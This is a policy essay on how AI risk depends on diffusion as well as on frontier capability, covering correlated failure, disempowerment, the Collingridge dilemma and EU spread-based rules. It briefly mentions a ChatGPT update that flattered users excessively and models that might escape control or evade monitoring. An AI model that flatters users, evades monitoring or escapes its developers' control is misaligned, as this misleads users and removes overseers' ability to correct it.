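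Because of these loops, neither half of the hold-one-fixed test is a realistic forecast. Investors would have less reason to fund frontier development if use stopped growing. If frontier capability stopped advancing, companies would probably put more money into products and sales, and use might spread faster than it does now.

### What survives of the two-track view

Frontier capability does limit which catastrophes are possible. An amateur can't make a pathogen using a model that lacks the necessary knowledge, and people won't lose most of their influence to machines that can't do most of their work. But the pace of frontier progress doesn't govern catastrophic risk, because access, permissions and defenders' readiness can greatly change the danger while the best model stays the same. Once models are good enough for vital decisions, the risk of correlated failure doesn't depend on further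 frontier progress.

The diffusion claim is right that everyday harm depends heavily on how fast and how widely people use AI, although better models can reduce the harm from each use. Its ceiling on how severe the harm can get is much harder to defend. Correlated failure could exceed that ceiling with today's models if hospitals, power grids and other vital services came to depend on the same AI systems and lost the staff who could do the work without them. No AI failure has yet come close, so this conclusion rests on reasoning about the mechanism and on experience with earlier technologies.

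Someone who expects AI progress to stall in 2027 should therefore worry much less about wage collapse and the full version of gradual disempowerment, but only slightly less about correlated failure.

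## Whether gradual spread leaves time to correct course

A company can release a new model overnight, but people usually take years to build it into their work. This might seem to make risks that grow with adoption less worrying than risks at the frontier, because people could change course before use is wide enough to do grave damage. The reassuring argument has four premises:

1. Harm shows while use is still limited.
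2. People trace the harm to its cause.
3. Someone has the power and the motive to act.
4. People can undo the step that caused the harm.

### Deployments that people reversed

All four premises held at Ford, which had relied increasingly on automated quality systems, with results that fell short. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that over three years the company hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers to look for likely failures before parts reached the factory floor. Illingworth's *The Work AI Handed Back* (2026) adds that in June 2026 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality, for the first time in sixteen years. Ford itself had to pay the warranty and recall costs that resulted from its mistake, and enough experienced engineers were still available.

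It's hard to tell how common such reversals are. SHL, a company that assesses job applicants, surveyed 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain. According to SmarterArticles, 19.1% of the Americans said AI had replaced them and that they were later asked to return. Applied to all 164 million American workers, that would be about 31 million people, but payroll data show no widespread displacement. Some respondents were probably counting smaller changes to their work.

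Other reversals have been much faster or much slower than Ford's. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it made the chatbot flatter users excessively. One company could undo the change for everyone, so relying on a single supplier can make failures easier to correct as well as larger.

The Dutch tax authority, by contrast, used a self-learning algorithm for about seven years to help choose which childcare benefit claims to investigate. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and some families lost their homes. The authority stopped using the algorithm in 2020, and the government resigned over the scandal the following January. Harsh laws also contributed to the harm, which is partly why it took so long to establish the algorithm's role.

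### Delays and thresholds

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give a good reason to expect early signs of trouble. They argue that an AI system has to perform reliably in less critical settings long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. A system that took instructions too literally, for example, would fail in those earlier settings.

This kind of testing works best for faults in a single system. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) warns that interactions between AI agents can produce unknown threats after deployment, even if developers understand each agent well. Social effects are also hard to foresee. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that in 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted AI's technical progress very accurately but was mostly wrong about its effects on society.

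Even if harm shows early, use keeps growing until somebody responds. Suppose it takes four years to recognize a harm and agree on what to do. If use doubles every four years, it will have doubled by then. If it doubles every year, it will have grown 16-fold. Slow spread therefore helps, but only if the response isn't just as slow.

Slow spread helps less when early use does no visible damage. In the earlier example, spare staff could cover for a failed AI until it did more than 20% of a country's work. Suppose people are first alarmed by a failure when AI does just over 20% of the work, use doubles every four years, and the response again takes four years. AI will be doing about 40% of the work before anyone acts, and a complete failure would then cut output by 20%. If no failure occurs in the meantime, there may be no alarm at all.

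Adoption isn't always slow. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators could be too late if adoption were very rapid, but in 2025 they had seen no examples of adoption at that speed in consequential tasks. The rapid growth in Anthropic's use of Claude for its own AI research is now a plausible example.

### Harm with many contributors

Harm is much easier to attribute to some technologies than to others. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transportation, where investigators can often link a crash to a faulty product, with social media, where research on harm remains inconclusive. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, they argue that AI's causal role is often far more indirect and diffuse than that of smoking or greenhouse gases.

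A harm can be invisible to every firm that contributes to it. Suppose 100 firms each handle 2,000 cases a year, and adopting AI raises their error rate from 1% to 1.2%. Each firm can then expect 24 errors a year instead of 20, but the number normally varies by about 4 or 5, so no firm can tell that anything has changed. Together, the firms can expect 2,400 errors instead of 2,000, and that total normally varies by only about 45, so anyone who could see all the records would notice the increase immediately.

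This is a strong argument for the shared incident reports that Bernardi and colleagues recommend. But pooled records can show only that errors have increased, not that AI is the reason. To establish the cause, researchers need to compare firms that use AI with similar firms that don't, and these become scarce as adoption spreads. Scientists studying lead in the 1960s also had trouble finding people who hadn't been exposed to it.

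### A hundred firms and one human check

People may understand a harm and still have no reason to stop causing it. Suppose each of 100 firms employs someone to check its AI's work. A firm that removes the check gains 10, but the added risk costs every firm 1, itself included. A firm that does this alone nets 9. If all 100 firms do it, each gains 10 and loses 100, so each is 90 worse off.

| Firms that have removed the check | Result for each of these firms | Result for each firm that kept it |
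|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9 | −1 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 50 | −40 | −50 |
| 99 | −89 | −99 |
| 100 | −90 | – |

A firm is 9 better off without the check, whatever the other firms do. Even the last firm to keep it, after watching the other 99 lose money, would improve its result from −99 to −90 by removing it. Slow spread doesn't help here, because firms have the same incentive to remove the check at every stage. Once all the checks are gone, a firm that restored its own would lose another 9.

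The result would be different if most of the damage fell on the firm that caused it. If the firm lost 11 instead of 1 by removing the check, it would keep the check without regulation. Ford's warranty costs gave it this kind of motive. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that accidents from badly regulated AI mainly harm the country that allows them. Markets can therefore correct many ordinary AI mistakes, but not the loss of a safeguard that mostly protects other people.

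A government could change the incentive by fining each firm more than 9 for removing the check, but it would have to be capable of acting. Kapoor and Narayanan, though optimists, are quite pessimistic about this. In their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that decades of accumulating procedures and veto points have weakened the American state. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures, such as transparency and auditing, that have support from people who disagree about AI risk.

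### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can control a technology early in its life, but don't yet know enough about its social effects to justify doing so. By the time they know about the harm, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Slow spread gives people more time to learn, but it also gives the technology more time to become entrenched.

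Entrenchment can come from the loss of skills, which can affect a whole profession if nobody new learns them. If 5% of the people who can do a job without AI leave each year and nobody replaces them, 77% will remain after five years but only 36% after twenty. Ford changed course while it could still find veterans. Of the people in the SHL survey whose employers had asked them to return, 8% said they wouldn't go back under any circumstances and 51% wanted a substantial raise.

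The cost of returning to human workers can give a firm a reason to keep a bad system, though the money already spent on the system does not. If rehiring and retraining would cost 40 and save 5 a year, the firm would need eight years to recover the cost. It may also have closed offices or sold equipment that the workers would need.

Political interests are harder to quantify. Companies that profit from a technology will defend it, and they often have the best information about it. Genus and Stirling describe the Kehoe problem, in which a few experts dominate research on a hazard. It is named after Robert Kehoe, who defended leaded gasoline. AI companies are in a similar position because they hold most of the records of how people use their models.

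Collingridge thought control was possible, and he recommended keeping several options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply. Long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure are signs that a technology will be hard to correct. AI data centers have all of these features, though many of the services that run on them are easy to cancel. A hospital, for example, can end a subscription in a month if its staff can still do the work.

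*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that history refutes the most extreme version of the dilemma. Rich democracies put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up. Regulators often lost the early political fights but won later, as the damage grew and better technology made controls cheaper. But the article adds that late control succeeds only if the damage doesn't cause sudden collapse or irreversible change in nature. It also lists AI among the technologies that are hard to regulate because they are diffuse and poorly defined.

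### Preparing before the harm is known

The best optimistic case comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who recommend building resilience in advance so that a society can limit the damage from whatever goes wrong, even if nobody predicted it. Their proposals include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and support for the free press and fair labor markets. These would be useful whether AI progress is fast or slow. They also favor competition and open models, partly to avoid dependence on a single shared model, but they acknowledge that these two measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

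Cybersecurity is Kapoor and Narayanan's most persuasive precedent for correcting course as a technology spreads. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and worms did billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their programs automatically and distributing fixes faster. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that earlier government action might have reduced the harm.

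In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that once a company has developed a capability, the cost of matching it falls quickly, so others will eventually have it. She calls the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, defenders can fix software, screen orders for dangerous DNA or stockpile protective equipment. Governments can lengthen the buffer by modestly delaying the capability's spread, or by forecasting it earlier so preparation starts sooner.

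Downloadable models trail the best public ones by only months, which isn't long enough to overhaul a country's power grid. Toner warns that her strategy could fail if AI advances very fast, and she limits her argument to misuse. For risks that grow with adoption, the relevant buffer is probably longer, because it extends past the point when a hospital can obtain a model and lasts until the hospital can no longer manage without it.

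Bernardi and colleagues define societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. In the notation used earlier, adaptation lowers R(C, A) without changing C or A. It can do so at three points:

- Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely. For example, a regulator could keep AI from making certain high-stakes decisions until trials had shown that it was trustworthy, as with new drugs.
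- Defense keeps the use from causing harm, for instance by having people audit an AI's decisions before anyone acts on them.
- Remedy limits the damage afterward. A government could remove a harmful AI decision-maker from a critical role, or compensate people who had lost their jobs.

This framework shows that a society can miss one chance to intervene and still have others. But the three kinds of protection can fail together, for instance if AI auditors share the blind spots of the systems they check. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that some damage is path-dependent. Instability after a major disruption to the labor market, for example, could be harder to manage than the early stages of automation.

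Interest in resilience has grown, but there is little evidence yet that resilience measures work for AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls incident response and resilience necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

### Which AI risks leave time

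The argument that gradual spread leaves time to correct course works best for herding in finance. A crash happens at a known time, investigators can reconstruct the trades, and regulators already have the authority to act. American exchanges introduced automatic trading halts after the crash of 1987, and regulators extended them to individual stocks after the flash crash of 2010. The main danger is that the first bank run in which AI agents withdraw the deposits could be very large.

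Correcting course also works fairly well for job losses if they are slow. Economists still disagree about how much AI has reduced hiring of young workers, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. But a government can pay unemployment benefits without knowing why people lost their jobs, so it doesn't have to wait for economists to agree. The weak point is political will, especially if support has to last for decades.

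Correlated failure is harder to correct in time because people may see nothing wrong until they have lost the ability to take over from the AI. Civil aviation shows that a society can manage rare disasters in complex systems. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes aviation's safety to redundant protections, standardized designs, competent operators and wide agreement that the danger is serious. AI has a few technically skilled suppliers, but its users are far more varied than airlines, and few people fear an AI outage as they fear a plane crash. Hospitals could expose the risk by regularly working without AI for a day, though each would bear the burden of doing so.

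The argument is weakest for gradual disempowerment, even though that is the slowest of the four risks. Early losses of influence are hard to see, no single organization causes them, and each organization may gain by delegating more to AI. To correct the problem, people would also need the influence they were losing. Public resistance of the kind Jedlička expects could still work while employers and governments need human workers and soldiers. But a slow decline gives people little reason to resist in any particular year, so they could fail to act while resistance would still work.

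## Rules triggered by spread instead of capability

If visible harm may come too late to act on, governments have to decide in advance what will trigger a rule. The trigger could be how capable a model is, how many people use it, or how much they depend on it. The main AI-specific triggers so far, in law and in proposals, are based on capability.

### Capability triggers

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the text of the law as of July 27, 2026, a model presumably has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Each operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A common estimate is

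operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are words or pieces of words in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10^25 and exceeds it. The company must then test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

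An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, but according to the National Law Review it did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. The threshold's main advantage is that a company can estimate a model's training computation before anyone uses the model. But computation is only a proxy for capability, and better training methods can produce more capability with less computation, so the Commission must update the threshold when necessary.

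On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposal has no legal force and doesn't name a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty.

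Its suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of p₁ to p_T, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ... + ln p_T)/T

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity scores and argued that a common metric could inform shared safety standards.

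Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Altman and Brockman's post four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. One is that loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns from text, and misses reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and gets feedback. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

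Companies could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would understate its capability. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways to pace development.

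Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some of its recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the delay to find better training methods.

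Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit would slow progress. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the downloadable frontier, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a gain that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a limit. Ivanov isn't sure the same would hold, since companies would work harder on other methods if they couldn't improve pretraining.

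Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions would improve a capability limit, but even a perfect limit would allow every hospital in a country to adopt the same existing model and dismiss the staff who could work without it.

### Spread triggers in European law

The AI Act refers to spread as "reach". It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. Wide use alone therefore doesn't meet the definition. The Act's Recital 111, a non-binding explanatory passage, is broader. Under it, a model presents systemic risk if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant market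 impact due to its reach.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of registered end users and whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The law presumes a high impact once a company has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

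That is a low threshold, since the EU has more than 30 million businesses and 10,000 is about 0.03% of them. But a model that meets it isn't automatically subject to the extra duties, because reach is only one of the criteria. The test also measures how many businesses have access to the model, which is a poor indicator of how much they rely on it.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research center, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose measuring reach through monthly reports. Companies that offer a model would report how many people had sent it more than a set number of requests, and the regulator would add up the reports for each model. Röttger and colleagues expect companies to start reporting at thousands of users, and reach to count toward systemic risk only at millions. If a bank's chatbot serves two million customers,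 the company that supplies the model may count the bank as a single user, so the bank would have to report as well.

Röttger and colleagues write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", one of the clearest statements of the diffusion claim's limit. However, they mainly consider how a biased model could gradually influence millions of people's beliefs. They leave out labor markets and the use of models in critical settings such as health care, infrastructure and finance, where a catastrophe from wide use is most plausible. Their study is therefore weak evidence for this limit, although it is good evidence about how to count users.

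The EU's Digital Services Act ties obligations to spread much more clearly. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. The law covers services rather than models, but it now overlaps with the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office now also supervises AI systems that are part of these very large services, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

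### Rules for shared failures and market panics

The obvious ways to reduce the risk of correlated failure are supplier diversity and regular practice at working without AI. EU cybersecurity law already requires hospitals, power companies and other essential organizations to plan how to keep operating during disruptions, but it doesn't require them to show that they could work without AI, and it doesn't stop most hospitals from choosing the same model.

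A rule that only required two suppliers could easily fail, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes and may run in the same data center. A better rule would require evidence that the backup works when the main system fails. An organization that spent one day every three months without AI, and lost 20% of its output on each of those days, would lose about 0.3% of its output over a year of 250 working days. That is a small loss if the alternative is a hospital that can't function in an outage.

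The best evidence for keeping a fallback comes from cyberattacks. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay studied American hospitals hit by ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays. They estimated that deaths among Medicare patients already in the hospital when an attack began rose from about three in 100 to about four in 100. Nobody has tested whether drills would prevent such deaths if AI failed.

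Finance has the most developed rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and plan how to leave those that support critical functions. Supervisors designate a supplier as critical based on how much financial firms depend on it and how easily they could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models.

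Britain has a similar regime, under which the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. Its rules took effect in January 2025, but a parliamentary committee found a year later that the Treasury hadn't designated any. The committee also recommended stress tests for AI-driven market shocks. The Bank of England had already run a market-wide exercise with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms. It showed that some investors expected to borrow more in a crisis than banks were willing to lend, which testing each firm alone would have missed. In an AI version of this exercise, regulators could feed one false report to every firm's systems and add up the resulting trades.

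Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, wrote to the G20 countries in August 2026 about the risks of frontier AI. The board called for common protocols for releasing frontier models and a stronger ability to recover when many institutions are disrupted at once, according to Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*. The board can't make binding rules, and the central banks' concerns about herding have so far led mostly to warnings.

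Many markets are already required by law to have circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large fall in prices. They work whether people or AI systems are selling. American exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, and did so four times in March 2020. But a badly designed breaker can make a panic worse. In January 2016 China abandoned its new system after four trading days, because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before the next halt. Trading halts also don't stop customers from withdrawing their bank deposits.

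### Rules for job losses and lost influence

Large American employers must generally give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Since March 2025, New York has also asked employers on its notice form whether automation or AI was a cause. Reportedly, none of the about 160 companies that filed notices by early 2026 said yes. AI may have played little part, but companies also have reason to avoid the publicity, and AI can be hard to separate from other causes.

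Layoff notices would miss much of the effect, because the American payroll data suggest that AI mainly reduces the hiring of young workers. A Senate bill introduced in November 2025 by Josh Hawley and Mark Warner would require companies to report jobs they left unfilled because of AI, as well as layoffs. This would measure the effect better, though it would still rely on companies to identify the cause.

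Other proposals would tax AI as it replaces workers. OpenAI has asked the American government to tax AI-driven profits and create a wealth fund, according to The Rundown AI's *Sam Altman's new 'social contract' for AI*. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, prefer a token tax, a surcharge on the tokens a model processes for a customer. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would owe ten cents for every dollar it billed for tokens. Tax revenue would therefore grow with use, even if models stopped improving.

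Cloud companies would check the bills, first by comparing the reported number of tokens with what they could observe from outside the model. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax as easy to audit and unlikely to hold back innovation, but these ratings are their own judgments. They acknowledge that taxing models that people run on their own computers is an open problem.

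The tax has a larger weakness if its purpose is to discourage companies from replacing workers. Irwin and colleagues would apply it only to final consumers, to avoid distorting investment. A student with a chatbot subscription would therefore pay it, but a company that replaced a hundred clerks with AI agents would pay nothing on the tokens those agents used. The design makes sense for raising revenue, but it doesn't reduce the company's incentive to replace the clerks.

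Collecting the tax where people use AI, rather than where the model runs, would let poorer countries tax foreign AI companies. This would help a country whose residents buy AI services, but it would do little for the Philippines if American companies used AI in the United States to replace Filipino call-center workers.

Irwin and colleagues also hope to prevent gradual disempowerment with token taxes, but a state that relied on those taxes would have as little incentive to serve its citizens as an oil state does. The money could keep people out of poverty without restoring their leverage over the government. A tax on consumers would at least give the government a reason to want people to have money to spend.

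Rules that require human participation address leverage more directly. EU data protection law generally gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. The AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and public benefits. The AI Omnibus postponed those rules from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

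The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. An official who has two minutes to review each AI recommendation meets the formal requirement but has little influence on the decision. To slow disempowerment, a rule would have to preserve roles in which people can refuse, for instance by requiring that only human police officers make arrests or that ministries keep enough staff to run vital services without AI. Such rules would be expensive, and a government that wanted to escape its citizens' control would have a strong reason to repeal them.

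### Objections to spread triggers

A rule triggered by spread may take effect too late. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 41 million average monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2025, just under the Digital Services Act's threshold, and about 120 million over the next six months. Services publish these numbers every six months, and the duties start four months after designation. At that rate of growth, use would increase almost sixfold over these ten months.

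Governments can reduce the delay by setting two thresholds, as Röttger and colleagues do, so that reporting starts long before the main duties. Where the danger is losing the ability to cover for AI when it fails, the main threshold also has to be well below the level of use at which a failure would do serious damage. In the earlier example, where spare staff could cover for AI up to 20% of a country's work, drills should probably start when AI does 10%.

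Another objection is that a product usually spreads because people find it useful, so the rule punishes success. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) argued for letting the AI of that time spread everywhere with minimal added regulation. Thresholds can also distort growth. In France, where many labor rules start at 50 employees, unusually many firms have 49. These problems are real, but their severity depends on what the rule requires once triggered. A ban at ten million users would be absurd, but a duty to report outages would cost a company of that size very little, and duties could increase gradually so that no single extra user added much expense.

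Counting each model's users would also miss many small models that behave alike. Regulators could group models that developers adapted from the same original model, or give the models in a sector the same test cases and look for shared mistakes. Jo and colleagues showed that the measured similarity depends on the baseline, so this test is better for deciding where to investigate than for imposing penalties automatically.

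The most serious objection to counting users is that risk depends more on what they let a model do. A million people who ask a chatbot for recipes pose less danger than one grid operator who lets it balance the power supply. Organizations know what they use a model for, and the EU's register of suppliers to financial firms shows that regulators can require them to report which critical functions depend on which supplier. This weakens Röttger and colleagues' assumption that regulators can't see what people use a model for. The AI Act also leaves some room to look beyond user counts. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it as a systemic risk, though these criteria describe what the model can do, not what its users let it do.

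### What each trigger would miss

The table uses invented numbers for a country with 1,000 hospitals and four kinds of AI system. The last column assumes that regulators ask what share of a vital service would struggle without each system.

| System | Training operations | Business users | Over 10^25 operations? | Over 10,000 business users? | Vital service depends on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
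| Unreleased frontier model | 10^26 | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Popular writing assistant | 10^24 | 2 million | No | Yes | No |
| Model that decides which patients are urgent | 10^23 | 900 hospitals | No | No | Yes |
| 20 versions of that model from different companies | 10^23 each | 45 hospitals each | No | No | Only if regulators group them |

A compute threshold covers an unreleased model that might help its developer's staff make a weapon or might escape their control, but it doesn't cover a system whose faults are shared by 90% of hospitals. A threshold of 10,000 business users doesn't cover the hospital system either, because there are fewer than 10,000 hospitals. It does cover a writing assistant that may subtly influence millions of people, though they could manage without it for a week.

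From December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk rules will cover systems that prioritize emergency patients, no matter how few hospitals use them. The rules would help find faults in the model, but a company can meet them for its own product without anyone checking how many other hospitals rely on the same model or whether their nurses can still work without it.

Using capability and spread together works only if either one is enough to trigger a rule. If a model had to be both highly capable and widely used, as the Act's definition of systemic risk can be read to require, none of the four systems would be covered. Separate triggers also allow different duties. The frontier developer should test for dangerous capabilities and protect its model from theft, while the hospitals should practice working without AI and report failures to a shared database. The writing assistant might need only an audit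 for bias.

Regulators would need more staff and more kinds of expertise to run both systems, as Röttger and colleagues warn. If they can't monitor every sector, they should start with the few services people can't do without for even a day, and measure dependence there before trying to count users everywhere.
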